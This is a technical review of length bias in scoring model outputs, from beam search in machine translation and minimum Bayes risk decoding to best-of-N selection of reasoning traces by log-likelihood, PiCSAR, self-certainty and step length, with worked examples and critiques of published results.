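Suppose a sentence needs a translation of about 12 tokens. Candidate A leaves out half the sentence, B is complete, and C is complete but repeats itself.

| | Tokens | Sum S | Average S / T | Word reward, γ = 0.7 | BP-Norm, L = 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | **−2.4** | **−0.40** | 1.8 | −1.40 |
| B | 12 | −5.4 | −0.45 | 3.0 | **−0.45** |
| C | 20 | −10.0 | −0.50 | **4.0** | −0.50 |

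Length normalization picks the truncated A, the word reward picks the repetitive C, and BP-Norm picks B. Length normalization fails here because A's few tokens are the most predictable. If the repeated text in C had been predictable enough, length normalization would have picked C instead.

The word reward selects B only if γ is between 0.5 and 0.575. Murray and Chiang's tuned values for their Russian–English system ranged from 0.562 to 0.716, depending on the beam width. Some of these values are within the range that selects B, but most are above it.

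BP-Norm is sensitive to the predicted length. If the network had predicted 13 tokens instead of 12, B's score would drop to −0.53 and C would rank first. The bounded reward is less sensitive to overestimates in this example. With r = 0.7, it selects B for any L from 11 to 18, because each of C's tokens beyond L lowers its score with no reward to offset the loss. If L is 10 or less, B's reward is too small and A ranks first.

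### When the search may stop

Changing the score also changes when a beam search can safely stop. Huang and colleagues prove that when S is the score, the search can stop once the best finished candidate scores at least as high as every unfinished one in the beam, because further tokens can only lower S.

With a length correction, an unfinished candidate's score can still rise. In the example, A finishes at step 6 with a sum of −2.4. Suppose B's first six tokens sum to −2.9. A search that ranks by S can stop there and return A, but a search that uses the word reward would miss B's higher final score if it stopped there.

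The bounded reward can never total more than r × L, so Huang and colleagues stop the search when the best unfinished candidate's S plus r × L is no higher than the best finished score. With r = 0.7 and L = 12, the maximum reward is 8.4. At step 6, B could still reach 5.5, which is above A's 1.8, so the search continues. At step 12, B finishes with 3.0. If C's first 12 tokens sum to −6.0, C can reach at most 2.4, which is below B's score, so the search ends.

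Length normalization and BP-Norm need a maximum output length, R, to decide when to stop the search. An unfinished candidate scores highest if every remaining token has probability 1 and it runs to the maximum length. Its average log-probability is then S / R, where S is the sum of its log-probabilities so far. Yang and colleagues stop when this value is no higher than the best finished score, and in their experiments they used the predicted length as R.

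According to *A Call for Clarity in Beam Search* (2022), the widely used fairseq and Hugging Face Transformers libraries stop a beam search of width k once k candidates have finished, and discard the unfinished ones. Short candidates finish first, so this rule can favor them even when the score does not.

### How much the corrections recovered

At a beam of 1000, the tuned word reward raised Murray and Chiang's Russian–English system from 3.7 BLEU to 25.7, and length normalization raised it to 25.3. At a beam of 10, the system scored 26.5 and 26.2 with the same corrections. The corrections removed most of the harm of wide search, but developers still had no reason to use it because the narrower beam scored higher. The corrections did not improve English–French, where the output was already slightly too long. At a beam of 10, that system scored 25.8 uncorrected, 25.5 with the reward and 25.4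 with normalization.

Yang and colleagues compared more methods on Chinese–English translation. The figures are test-set averages over beam sizes of 39, 40 and 41, except for the uncorrected system's.

| Score | BLEU | Length ratio |
|---|---|---|
| No correction, beam of 5 | 32.88 | 0.87 |
| Length normalization | 34.26 | 0.88 |
| Google's formula, α = β = 0.3 | 34.41 | 0.88 |
| Length normalization, improved stopping rule | 35.14 | 0.91 |
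| Bounded reward, fixed ratio | 35.98 | 0.98 |
| Bounded reward, predicted length | 36.13 | 0.97 |
| BP-Norm | 36.22 | 0.99 |
| Adaptive reward | 36.23 | 0.98 |

BP-Norm scored almost two points higher than ordinary length normalization, but 0.9 points of that gain came from a better stopping rule, which alone raised length normalization from 34.26 to 35.14. With BP-Norm's length correction, widening the beam from about 15 to about 40 raised the score slightly, from 35.84 to 36.22.

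The rest of BP-Norm's advantage comes from producing more text. Dividing out BLEU's brevity penalty, using the rounded length ratios, leaves a word-overlap score of about 39 for length normalization and 37 for BP-Norm. BP-Norm's longer translations matched the references slightly less well but left out less. That is probably a real improvement for readers, though BLEU tends to favor a score built to resemble it.

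### Minimum Bayes risk decoding

Minimum Bayes risk decoding gives up the search for the most probable translation. Of N sampled translations y₁ … y_N, it returns the one most similar on average to them all:

choose the y that maximizes (1/N) × [u(y, y₁) + … + u(y, y_N)]

The function u is an automatic translation metric. It normally compares an output with a human reference, but here the samples themselves serve as the references. The method needs about N² comparisons, or roughly a million for 1,024 samples. The main alternative uses a model trained to estimate quality without a reference. It scores each candidate once, so it needs only N scores.

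Neither S nor T appears in the formula, so length affects the result only through the samples and the metric. The method assumes that good translations resemble one another more than bad ones do. It also relies on the model's own samples to set a normal length, and *Is MAP Decoding All You Need?* found that these samples were reasonably close in length to human translations.

Müller and Sennrich (2021), in *Understanding the Properties of Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding in Neural Machine Translation*, found that minimum Bayes risk decoding still had a length bias and overused common words, and they attributed both faults to the metrics it used. But it also made systems more robust to copied sentences in the training data and to text from unfamiliar domains.

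The method remains common in translation with large language models. At the 2025 Conference on Machine Translation, 11 of 36 participating teams used it, as Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues (2025) report in *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*. One of them, Algharb, combined it with quality estimation on a 14-billion-parameter model and ranked first for English–Chinese. But the best system overall was Gemini 2.5 Pro, which the organizers prompted for a translation without selecting among candidates. These rankings compare whole systems, so they don't show how much the decoding method contributed.

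Automatic evaluation can overrate systems that choose their translations using similar metrics. Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues (2025) warned in *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* that their metric-based ranking might favor systems that use minimum Bayes risk decoding or quality estimation, both of which choose translations this way.

To examine how many samples the method needs, Garcia Gilabert, Sennrich and Martins (2026), in *When is more search useful?*, drew 1,024 translations per sentence from four language models. For one of them, TowerPlus-2B, about 60% of sentences reached at least 95% of their possible gain by 128 samples, while others kept improving. For minimum Bayes risk decoding, the main analysis used the same metric to select translations and to measure the gain, so the results may not hold for other measures of quality.

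The metrics may be unable to identify the best of several good translations. Wu, Troshin and colleagues (2026), in *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task*, used several quality-estimation metrics to rank eight translations of each text, many from leading systems. The metrics ranked the best translation first little more often than chance. Language models that compared the translations in pairs did better, and the strongest picked the best translation in up to 37% of cases for English–Russian. Wu and colleagues did not test minimum Bayes risk decoding, but the metrics it usually uses are closely related to the ones they tested.

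### What could replace the source sentence

The most successful corrections to S assume that the source sentence predicts how long the translation should be. This is largely true for translation, since the source fixes what the output must contain. A crude estimate was enough in Yang and colleagues' tests, where using a predicted ratio instead of a fixed one improved the bounded reward's results by only 0.15 BLEU. Stahlberg writes that translation length is hard to predict accurately enough to impose on a model during generation. Choosing among finished candidates requires less accuracy, because a rough estimate can still rule out those that are much too short.

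A reasoning problem has no such ratio. A one-line mathematics question might need two lines of algebra or several pages, and two correct solutions to it can differ greatly in length. With a limit of 32,000 tokens, the stopping rule for averages would also almost never end the search early, because S / R stays close to zero for most of it.

One substitute would be a model that predicts the length of a successful trace from the question. It would have to account for how hard the question is for the model answering it and how much that model tends to write. A loosely related result from translation is discouraging. Garcia Gilabert and colleagues tried to predict how many samples a source sentence would need from the sentence alone, and the correlations never exceeded 0.37.

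The median length of the model's own attempts at a question would be easier to obtain. But if most attempts skip a necessary step, the median will be too short, and a bounded reward based on it would give a complete trace no credit for its extra length. A coverage check could test whether a trace uses every condition stated in the question, but it could miss skipped intermediate steps because the question does not list them.

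Another option is to compare only traces of similar length. Stahlberg and Byrne found good translations with exact search once they fixed the length, so likelihood may be more useful within a narrow range of lengths. A system would still need another way to choose between the best short trace and the best long one.

Minimum Bayes risk decoding can avoid the length problem for questions with a definite answer. If the utility u is 1 when two traces reach the same final answer and 0 otherwise, the highest-scoring trace is any trace with the most common answer, so the method is identical to majority vote. It needs no estimate of the right length, but it scores all traces with the same answer equally, so it cannot identify which has the best reasoning.

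## Picking one trace from many by summed log-likelihood

A reasoning problem gives no reliable target length, but a best-of-N system can still keep the trace with the highest summed log-likelihood S, without correcting for length. This favors short outputs, as it does in translation, where short outputs were bad because they left out part of the source. In reasoning, however, short traces are often better than long ones, so the bias can raise accuracy.

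Two studies of this rule seem to contradict each other. *PiCSAR* (Leang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) reports that a score made up mostly of S beats majority vote in most of its tests. Zenn and Geiping find that among responses to a single prompt, the more probable ones are on average no more likely to be correct.

### How PiCSAR scores a trace

PiCSAR stands for Probabilistic Confidence Selection and Ranking. For a question x, a trace r and the answer y that the trace reaches, the score is

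score = log p(r | x) + log p(y | x, r, a)

where a is an added instruction that asks for the final answer. The first term is S. The method needs no training and works as follows:

1. Draw k traces from the model, usually six.
2. For each trace, add up the log-probabilities of its tokens.
3. Extract the final answer from the trace.
4. Show the model the question, the trace and the added instruction, and compute the log-probability of the extracted answer.
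5. Add the two numbers and return the trace with the highest total.

The instruction in step 4 makes the answers comparable. Without it, the model spreads its probability over many ways of continuing the text, and the probability of an answer depends partly on what might follow it. The exact wording hardly matters, as five versions gave between 54.0% and 54.6% accuracy with Llama-3.1-8B on MATH-500.

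In one of the paper's examples, a farmer gives her chickens two of their three daily meals, and the problem is to find how much feed is left for the third. A correct trace scores −36.76, while a trace with the same number of steps that wrongly uses the daily ration as the ration per meal scores −112.79.

S usually dominates PiCSAR's total score, so PiCSAR ranks traces mainly by S, and the answer term decides between traces with close S values. For Llama-3.1-8B on MATH-500, S averaged −45.8 for correct traces and −67.4 for incorrect ones, a gap of about 22. The answer term averaged −4.2 and −5.8, a gap of about 1.5.

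### Accuracy compared with majority vote

Leang and colleagues tested five ordinary language models and three reasoning models, which write much longer traces. Two of the reasoning models are small and were trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1, and the third is Qwen3-8B with thinking mode on. The table gives the percentage of correct answers with six traces per question. AIME 2024 is a set of 30 competition mathematics problems. The last column gives the percentage of questions with at least one correct trace among the six, the highest accuracy any selection rule could reach.

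| Model and test | Majority vote | PiCSAR | PiCSAR-N | S only | S / T only | Answer term only | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, MATH-500 | 46.3 | 53.3 | 51.5 | 53.1 | 50.7 | 49.3 | 72.8 |
| Gemma-2-9B, MATH-500 | 41.6 | 46.5 | 46.6 | 45.9 | 46.3 | 46.5 | 58.5 |
| Qwen3-8B, no thinking, MATH-500 | 73.0 | 73.7 | 73.8 | 73.5 | 71.9 | 71.1 | 81.1 |
| R1-distilled Llama 8B, AIME 2024 | 38.9 | 47.8 | 40.0 | 44.4 | 33.3 | 42.2 | 66.7 |
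| R1-distilled Qwen 7B, AIME 2024 | 47.8 | 61.1 | 57.8 | 57.8 | 54.4 | 50.0 | 72.2 |
| Qwen3-8B, thinking, AIME 2024 | 77.2 | 81.3 | 76.7 | 80.0 | 67.8 | 76.7 | 87.8 |

PiCSAR beats majority vote in every row, by up to 13 points, which is four problems on AIME 2024. The figures are averages over three runs.

Majority vote was an unusually weak baseline here. For the distilled Qwen model on AIME 2024, it scored below the average single trace, which was right 49.4% of the time. Six votes often end in a tie, and the researchers broke ties at random. Larger votes do much better. In *Think Deep, Not Just Long* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026), voting over 48 traces raised the accuracy of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b on AIME 2025 from 80.0% to 92.7%. The average single trace is a fairer baseline for judging whether PiCSAR selects well, and PiCSAR beat it on AIME 2024 by 9.8, 11.7 and 6.0 points for the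 three reasoning models.

PiCSAR was also nearly as accurate as reward models, which are separate models trained to score outputs. Its accuracy on MATH-500, averaged over four models, was 64.5%, compared with 65.0% and 65.7% for two leading reward models.

### The argument for leaving the sum alone

Leang and colleagues know that S penalizes length and consider it an advantage. They argue that a good trace moves efficiently toward its answer, while a bad one repeats itself and accumulates negative log-probabilities.

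Their most direct evidence comes from ranking the six traces for each MATH-500 problem by PiCSAR score. For Llama-3.1-8B, the top-ranked traces averaged 16.4 sentences and were right 53.3% of the time. Traces ranked third averaged 22.9 sentences and were right 48.8% of the time, and the bottom-ranked traces averaged 64.7 sentences and were right 44.2% of the time. Higher-ranked traces were also shorter and more accurate for the other four ordinary models, but the differences in length were smaller. For Gemma-2-9B, the average length rose only from 8.5 sentences for the top-ranked traces to 11.6 for the bottom-ranked ones, while accuracy fell from 46.5% to 41.6%.

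A second piece of evidence splits the traces of Llama-3.1-8B at the median of each term, which gives four groups with these accuracies:

| | Answer term below median | Answer term above median |
|---|---|---|
| **S above median** | 62.2% | 71.7% |
| **S below median** | 31.6% | 39.0% |

Accuracy rises by 31 to 33 points from low to high S, but by only 7 to 10 points from a low to a high answer term.

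The researchers also measure what they call information density. They track the model's log-probability for the final answer after each sentence of a trace, and count a sentence as a peak if this value is unusually high for that problem. Density is the number of peaks per sentence, and it is higher in top-ranked traces. But in four of the five models, bottom-ranked traces have more peaks in total (2.5 per trace versus 1.9 for Llama-3.1-8B). Their density is lower because they have four times as many sentences, so for these models density is largely another measure of length.

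How the answer's probability changes over a trace is more informative. For Qwen3-8B on AIME 2024, the highest-scoring traces were about 650 sentences long, and the log-probability of the answer rose from about −9.5 to −0.5. In the lowest-scoring traces, which were about 1,700 sentences long, it fluctuated between −5 and −7 without settling. If both groups cover the same problems, the extra thousand sentences did little to make the answer more probable.

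S is also sometimes higher for the longer trace. In a question about the cost of returning a book, the correct trace was 67 tokens longer than the incorrect one and still scored 106 points higher. This single pair shows only that a longer trace can overcome the length penalty.

### PiCSAR-N, the length-normalized variant

PiCSAR-N divides the first term by the number of tokens T and leaves the second as it was:

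score = S / T + log p(y | x, r, a)

Leang and colleagues report that this variant beats the original in 20 of 40 comparisons on ordinary models. They conclude that PiCSAR does not succeed only by favoring shorter traces. That conclusion is weaker than it seems, for two reasons.

Some of the published figures for PiCSAR-N cannot be right. The row for Llama-3.1-70B repeats several values from the row for Qwen3-8B. In the results for reasoning models, Qwen3-8B scores 89.67% on MATH-500 with PiCSAR-N, above the 84.00% ceiling for any selection rule.

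The formula also changes the relative weight of its two terms, because it divides only the first, S, by the number of tokens. An S of −45 over 300 tokens averages −0.15, and differences between traces shrink to a few hundredths, while the answer term still varies by whole units. The answer term therefore mostly determines the score, as S did before the division.

The columns "S only" and "S / T only" make a cleaner comparison because neither includes the answer. S beat the average, S / T, in all nine combinations of the three reasoning models with two AIME tests and GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options each. On three easier sets of mathematics problems, the average did better in five of nine combinations. With ordinary models on GPQA-Diamond, the average often became less accurate as the number of traces grew. Llama-3.1-8B, for example, scored 22.1% with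 six traces and 18.4% with 32, both below the 25% expected from guessing.

The researchers suggest using PiCSAR-N, which divides by length, for weaker models that tend to produce long, plausible text without making progress. This recommendation is hard to follow, because such text has a very low S and the original score already ranks it near the bottom. Dividing by length would remove that penalty where, by the researchers' own argument, it is most useful.

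### Four ways to compare probability with correctness

Zenn and Geiping tested when probable outputs are correct, using base and fine-tuned models from the Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and Olmo3 families. They took up to 500 prompts from each of six benchmarks, which cover mathematics, science, medicine, general knowledge, programming and following formatting instructions. They compared eight ways of generating text, including best-of-N by sequence probability, beam search and ordinary sampling at a low temperature, which makes probable tokens even more probable.

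They then asked whether probability and correctness rise together, and varied a different thing each time.

| What varies | Result |
|---|---|
| The generation method | No consistent direction across models and benchmarks |
| A setting of one method, such as N | Probability almost always rises; accuracy rises about as often as it falls |
| The prompt, within one benchmark | Usually a positive link, strongest on MATH-500 |
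| The response, for one prompt | Correlations spread evenly around zero, except on MATH-500, where the average is positive |

The last row, which is the one that matters for best-of-N, shows the correlation between the rank of each response's probability and whether the response was correct, using 32 low-temperature responses per prompt. The correlation varied widely but tended to be higher for prompts that the model usually got right, where selection is needed least.

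Weighting each trace's vote by its probability gave a matching result. For low-temperature samples, this was usually less accurate than a plain majority vote. One possible reason is that modest differences in S correspond to enormous ratios of probability. With raw probabilities as weights, a single trace therefore often decides the vote, even when the others agree on a different answer.

Leang and colleagues report the opposite for votes weighted by PiCSAR scores. For Llama-3.1-8B on MATH-500, the weighted vote reached 62.5%, versus 46.3% for a plain majority vote. However, their table gives identical figures for two Qwen3 models, and on TheoremQA, a scientific reasoning benchmark, the weighted vote exceeds the ceiling for both Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B. Until someone repeats the test, their result is weak evidence against the other one.

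The effect on length was smaller than one might expect from how S is calculated. Best-of-N returned shorter outputs than power sampling, which draws whole outputs in proportion to a power of their probability. But the lengths from most methods overlapped, and best-of-N outputs were not clearly shorter than those from ordinary low-temperature sampling. Low temperature makes the candidates more alike, and Zenn and Geiping capped outputs at 3,072 tokens, so the candidates ranked by S differed little in length.

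Beam search was the exception, erring toward long outputs. The version tested used length normalization and at most three beams. It produced very long outputs that had much lower total probability than those from the other methods and were often less accurate. In translation, the same correction had also lengthened outputs, but it improved them.

### Why easy questions create a misleading correlation

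Easy questions tend to get short traces and correct answers, and short traces have high sums. When a researcher pools traces from many questions, high sums and correct answers therefore occur together, even if the sum doesn't help pick among traces for the same question.

The following invented example has two questions with four traces each. Every trace has an average log-likelihood of −0.20, so S depends only on length.

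| Rank by S | Easy question | Hard question |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 150 tokens, S = −30, **right** | 900 tokens, S = −180, wrong |
| 2 | 200 tokens, S = −40, wrong | 1,000 tokens, S = −200, **right** |
| 3 | 210 tokens, S = −42, **right** | 1,025 tokens, S = −205, wrong |
| 4 | 240 tokens, S = −48, **right** | 1,075 tokens, S = −215, wrong |

In the pool of eight, three of the four traces with the highest S are right, compared with one of the other four. However, picking the trace with the highest S for each question gives one right answer out of two, the same as the average from picking at random. Within each question, correct and incorrect traces have the same mean S, −40 for the easy question and −200 for the hard one.

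*Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs* (Taubenfeld, Sheffer et al., 2025) makes the same point about confidence scores in general. It describes a hypothetical model that gets easy questions right 95% of the time and hard ones 5% of the time, with a score of 0.95 for every answer to an easy question and 0.05 for every answer to a hard one. The score is perfectly calibrated, but it can't help choose an answer because all answers to the same question get the same score.

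To avoid the problem, they propose measuring how often the right response scores higher than the wrong one, across all pairs of right and wrong responses to the same question. An uninformative score gets 50%. Across nine models and four datasets, a model's yes-or-no verdict on its own answer reached only 52.2%, although this method's scores were among the best calibrated. A length-normalized response probability reached 59.0%. They did not test the unnormalized sum.

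Dividing by length does not remove the effect of pooling. When Zenn and Geiping replaced the summed log-likelihood with the per-token average, the rank correlations across each benchmark hardly changed. Apparently, models both assign higher probability to each token and write fewer tokens on questions that are easy for them.

The objection applies to several of PiCSAR's supporting results. The four-group accuracies come from traces for many different problems, so part of the 31-to-33-point advantage of high S reflects easy problems. The objection also applies to the statistical tests, whose published values imply about 500 data points, the number of problems in MATH-500. The tests therefore probably use one trace per problem and never compare traces for the same problem. Leang and colleagues also report that the distilled Qwen model was right 92.7% of the time on AIME 2025 when its traces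 had 1,000 to 5,000 tokens, and 14.1% when they had more than 10,000. Differences in problem difficulty could produce much of that gap even if length had no effect within any problem.

The objection does not apply to the accuracy comparisons, because PiCSAR chose among six traces for the same question. Nor does it apply to the ranking by score, because each problem contributes one trace to each rank. In that ranking, the difference between the top-ranked and bottom-ranked of the six traces was 9.1 points for Llama-3.1-8B and between 4.3 and 4.9 for the other four models. The score therefore carries some information within a question, but far less than the four-group table suggests.

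The two studies disagree even less on Qwen3-8B without thinking, which both tested. On GPQA-Diamond, where the correlation within a prompt was near zero, PiCSAR with six traces scored 47.0% and majority vote 47.5%. On MATH-500, the one benchmark with a positive correlation, PiCSAR gained less than a point. With thinking on, the same model went from 54.2% to 59.4% on GPQA-Diamond. Likelihood therefore seems to help most when traces are long and vary widely in length. Zenn and Geiping could not test that case properly because their thinking models often reached the 3,072-token limit before answering.

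### Whether the shortest trace would do as well

If S helps mainly when lengths vary, a system might get the same benefit by picking the shortest trace and ignoring probability. Hassid, Synnaeve and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Overthink it. Preferring Shorter Thinking Chains for Improved LLM Reasoning*, tested that rule. They drew 20 traces per question from four reasoning models, set aside those that hit a limit of 32,768 tokens, and compared the shortest, the longest and a random trace. These are the average accuracies on three sets of competition mathematics problems:

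| Model | Longest | Random | Shortest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-Nemotron-Super-49B | 28.9 | 47.7 | 63.4 |
| R1-distilled Qwen 32B | 37.8 | 55.5 | 60.0 |
| QwQ-32B | 56.7 | 68.9 | 71.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (May 2025 version) | 58.9 | 78.2 | 83.3 |

On GPQA-Diamond, choosing the shortest trace instead of a random one changed the score by between −0.4 and +4.0 points. The shortest trace did better than majority vote with few samples, but the vote overtook it by ten samples for three of the four models. A vote among the first three traces to finish did better than either method in nearly all cases.

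These comparisons are between traces for the same question, so differences in difficulty between questions cannot explain the results. Difficulty still had a large effect on length. The Nemotron model's traces averaged 5,700 tokens on the third of mathematics problems that were easiest for it and 16,600 on the hardest third. Correct attempts were shorter than incorrect ones in both thirds.

The decisive control would take the trace with the highest S and the shortest trace from the same pool and compare their accuracy. None of these studies reports this comparison. Leang and colleagues cite the work on short traces and measure length in detail, but their baselines do not include the shortest trace. Hassid and colleagues compare short traces with majority vote. The control would need no new samples, only the lengths and scores that PiCSAR already computes. Only questions where the two rules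 pick different traces would be informative, and there may be few of them when traces vary much more in length than in average log-likelihood per token.

PiCSAR's results offer an indirect test. If the average log-likelihood, S / T, carried most of the useful information in S, it should select well alone. Across the nine hard combinations of reasoning model and test, picking by S beat the average single trace by a mean of 5.7 points, while picking by S / T fell 0.6 points below it. We would expect this result if most of S's advantage came from length. The results don't prove this, because the average has its own bias toward long, predictable text, which could cancel out useful information. The samples are also small, with 30 problems in each AIME set.

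The results for the answer term look more like evidence that likelihood itself helps with selection. On the same nine combinations, the answer term beat the average single trace by 4.2 points without using trace length. On GPQA-Diamond, where the answer is a single letter, it selected traces better than S did for all three reasoning models. The probability of the answer given the trace may be more useful for selection than the probability of the trace itself.

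The closest published comparison of length with likelihood uses average log-likelihood instead of the sum. Chen and colleagues drew 25 traces per question from eight configurations of reasoning models on four benchmarks. For both shortness and average log-likelihood, they sorted the traces into five bins by score and correlated the score with accuracy across the bins. The mean correlation was 0.594 for shortness and 0.527 for average log-likelihood. They do not describe sorting each question's traces separately, so pooling traces across questions may inflate both correlations.

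The correlations reported for average log-likelihood and perplexity are another reason for caution. They differ greatly (0.616 and −0.677 in one case), even though the two measures always rank traces in the same order. It is hard to see how identical bins could produce such different results.

Their voting experiment is easier to interpret because it compares traces only within the same question. From 48 traces, they kept either the shortest half or the half with the highest self-certainty, a confidence score averaged over tokens, and then took a majority vote. They computed self-certainty from only the first 50 tokens of each trace. Across two models and four benchmarks, self-certainty did better in three of the eight comparisons, the shortest half did better in one, and four were tied.

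*Is Token Confidence Just Chain Length?* (2026) examines a method that filters traces by their token confidence and concludes that, on the traces studied, much of what the filter detects is length. This result also concerns confidence per token rather than the sum S. Since S adds a log-probability for every token, it probably depends on length at least as much.

Althoubi shows that a signal that seems to predict correctness can be a proxy for length. Counting words such as "maybe" and "wait" separated right from wrong answers by Qwen3-8B on MATH-500 with an AUROC of 0.807. This fell to 0.474, slightly worse than guessing, after the part of the count explained by length was removed. Sequence log-probability, however, is not interchangeable with length, at least across questions. When the signals were applied to a benchmark other than the one used for fitting, log-probability improved in six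 of eight models, while length deteriorated the most of any signal in six of the eight and nearly the most in the other two.

Short traces are not always better, and selecting by S should also fail where they are worse. On the hardest third of GPQA-Diamond, Hassid and colleagues found that correct traces were as long as incorrect ones or slightly longer for all four models. Chen and colleagues found that when gpt-oss-120b ran at its lowest reasoning effort, longer traces were more accurate on three of four benchmarks, with correlations between 0.50 and 0.87. At higher effort, the relation reversed. A model that already writes too little is like the translation systems, and a rule that favors a high S would favor even shorter output.

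## Picking traces by average log-likelihood

The summed log-likelihood S falls with every token, so developers often rank traces by the average, S / T, as translation researchers did. This removes the automatic penalty on long traces, but the average can still change with length because long traces often contain a larger share of easy tokens, which raise the average.

On GSM8K, a set of grade-school arithmetic word problems, Vashurin and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 8B's uncertainty rose with answer length when measured by S, with a slope of 0.418 on their normalized scale. Measured by perplexity, it fell, with a slope of −0.109, even though longer answers were less accurate. Their length correction improved perplexity's ranking of the answers from 0.30 to 0.38, on a scale where 0 is random and 1 is perfect. For Gemma 2 9B, it improved the ranking from 0.25 to 0.36.

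Dividing by length can also discard useful information. *TokUR* (2025), which proposes another uncertainty score, reports that normalization made log-likelihood worse at detecting incorrect reasoning on three mathematics datasets, and that length alone, with shorter traces counted as better, was a competitive detector. Similarly, in the PiCSAR experiments, selecting by S worked better than selecting by S / T on hard problems.

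### Self-certainty

Kang, Zhao and Song (2025), in *Scalable Best-of-N Selection for Large Language Models via Self-Certainty*, proposed a score that uses the model's whole prediction at each position. Average log-likelihood uses only the probability of the token that the model actually wrote. If V is the number of tokens in the vocabulary and p_t(v) is the probability of token v at position t, then

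self-certainty = −(1 / (T × V)) × Σ_t Σ_v log(V × p_t(v))

At each position, this measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the uniform distribution, in which every token is equally likely, to the model's prediction. It is zero when the prediction is uniform and rises as the model concentrates its probability on fewer tokens.

Suppose a model has a vocabulary of four tokens and gives one a probability of 0.97 and the others 0.01 each. If it writes the likely token, the log-likelihood is −0.030 and the self-certainty is 2.08. If the probabilities are instead 0.997 and 0.001, the log-likelihood rises only to −0.003, but the self-certainty rises to 3.80. Log-likelihood barely distinguishes a confident prediction from a very confident one, so its average depends mostly on how often the model's predictions were uncertain.

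Kang and colleagues drew 64 responses per question from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on LiveBench-Math, discarded those without a readable answer, and used each score to select the best of the first 4, 8, 16, 32 or 64. Only self-certainty's accuracy kept improving up to 64 responses. The accuracy of perplexity, entropy and the other scores leveled off or declined after 16.

They then compared self-certainty with majority vote on four benchmarks. The first column gives the accuracy of taking the first readable answer.

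| Benchmark | Responses | First answer | Self-certainty | Majority vote | Weighted vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveBench-Math | 32 | 17.7 | 22.0 | 26.3 | 26.7 |
| GSM8K | 64 | 82.1 | 88.9 | 91.0 | 91.0 |
| MATH | 64 | 49.1 | 56.7 | 63.4 | 64.1 |
| CRUXEval-O (predicting program output) | 64 | 42.9 | 45.8 | 50.4 | 50.9 |

Selecting by self-certainty beat taking the first answer but lost to majority vote on every benchmark. The weighted vote ranks the N responses by self-certainty and gives (N − r + 1)^p votes to the response at rank r. With p = 1.2 and 64 responses, the top response gets about 147 votes and the bottom one gets 1. Even so, the weighting added at most 0.7 points to a plain vote. Self-certainty is more useful for tasks such as writing code, where correct outputs rarely match, so a vote on exact answers cannot work.

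Kang and colleagues plotted each score against response length to explain self-certainty's advantage over the others. Perplexity, entropy and two related scores indicated more confidence in longer responses, while self-certainty barely changed with length. Perplexity also indicated high confidence in responses that never reached an answer, often because the model had repeated itself, stopped early or rambled. The researchers conclude that a model cannot raise its self-certainty just by writing more.

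The plots are not enough to support that conclusion. They cover one model on one benchmark, and they pool responses to different questions, so they do not isolate the effect of length within a question. Self-certainty is also an average over tokens, and its definition does not make it independent of length. *Is Token Confidence Just Chain Length?* tests a similar score that averages over only the 20 most likely tokens at each position. Among correct traces, the score's rank correlation with length was only −0.08 on MATH-500 but −0.50 on GSM8K, where it clearly favored shorter traces.

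### Why long steps raise the average

Developers often train a small model on traces written by larger ones, keeping the traces to which the small model assigns the highest average log-likelihood, on the theory that these suit it best. Wang, Miao and colleagues (2026) found in *On the Step Length Confounding in LLM Reasoning Data Selection* that this rule favors traces with longer steps, where a step is roughly a sentence.

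In one experiment, researchers collected five traces from each of four large models for each of 800 mathematics problems. They scored each problem's 20 traces by average log-likelihood under Qwen3-4B-Base and kept the five with the highest scores. Nearly all the traces had the correct final answer, so correctness cannot explain the ranking. The selected traces had clearly longer steps than the rejected ones, whose steps averaged about 30 tokens. Selecting by entropy or by a score that averages within each step first had the same effect.

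The cause is the first token of a step, which sets what the model does next. "Wait", "But" and "So" may all be reasonable openings, so each gets a modest probability. Once a sentence is underway, the rest is easier to predict. Two other studies support this explanation. In *Beyond the 80/20 Rule* (2025), about half the tokens in reasoning traces had almost no entropy, and the tokens with the highest entropy usually linked one part of the reasoning to the next. *Mitigating Overthinking in Large Reasoning Language Models via Reasoning Path Deviation Monitoring* (2026) reports that 60% of tokens contributed almost nothing to total entropy, so a trace's average entropy roughly measures how densely such transitions occur.

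The effect follows from a short calculation. Suppose a trace has K steps and T tokens. Let a be the average log-probability of the K opening tokens and b the average for all the others. Then

S = K × a + (T − K) × b

and dividing by T gives

S / T = b − (K / T) × (b − a)

Since b is higher than a, the second term is a penalty. It is proportional to K / T, the number of steps per token, which is one divided by the average step length. Doubling the average step length halves the penalty. If a, b and the average step length stay the same, the total length has no effect on the average.

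For example, let a = −5 and b = −0.3.

| Trace | Tokens | Steps | Tokens per step | Sum S | Average S / T |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 3,000 | 100 | 30 | −1,370 | −0.457 |
| Q | 3,000 | 50 | 60 | −1,135 | −0.378 |
| R | 6,000 | 200 | 30 | −2,740 | −0.457 |

Q has the highest average log-likelihood only because it starts half as many steps per token as P and R. P and R have the same average, although R is twice as long as P. Summed log-likelihood also ranks Q above P, but R's sum is far lower than either.

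In real sentences, the model is often uncertain beyond the first token. In an example from Wang and colleagues, the eight-token sentence "But again, only some cases are covered" has an average log-likelihood of −2.15, while a 67-token sentence that also begins "But again" averages −0.41. Removing the first token from each changes the averages to about −1.51 and −0.33, which narrows the gap by only about a third. The second and third tokens of the short sentence are also improbable, with log-probabilities of −4.38 and −2.46. *Is Token Confidence Just Chain Length?* found a similar pattern around words such as "Wait", where confidence dropped sharply and took about 50 tokens to recover.

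Some of the penalty on short steps may be justified. In the same study, incorrect traces contained more of these words than correct ones: 6.7 versus 5.8 per thousand tokens on MATH-500, and 7.7 versus 6.9 on GSM8K. But a short check that catches a mistake also begins with an improbable word, so the average penalizes it as well as aimless hesitation.

### Why the selected traces were shorter

Wang and colleagues report two findings that seem to conflict. The selected traces averaged about 9,800 tokens and the rejected ones about 15,400, which suggests that the score favors shorter traces. But in their plot, average log-likelihood rose with trace length.

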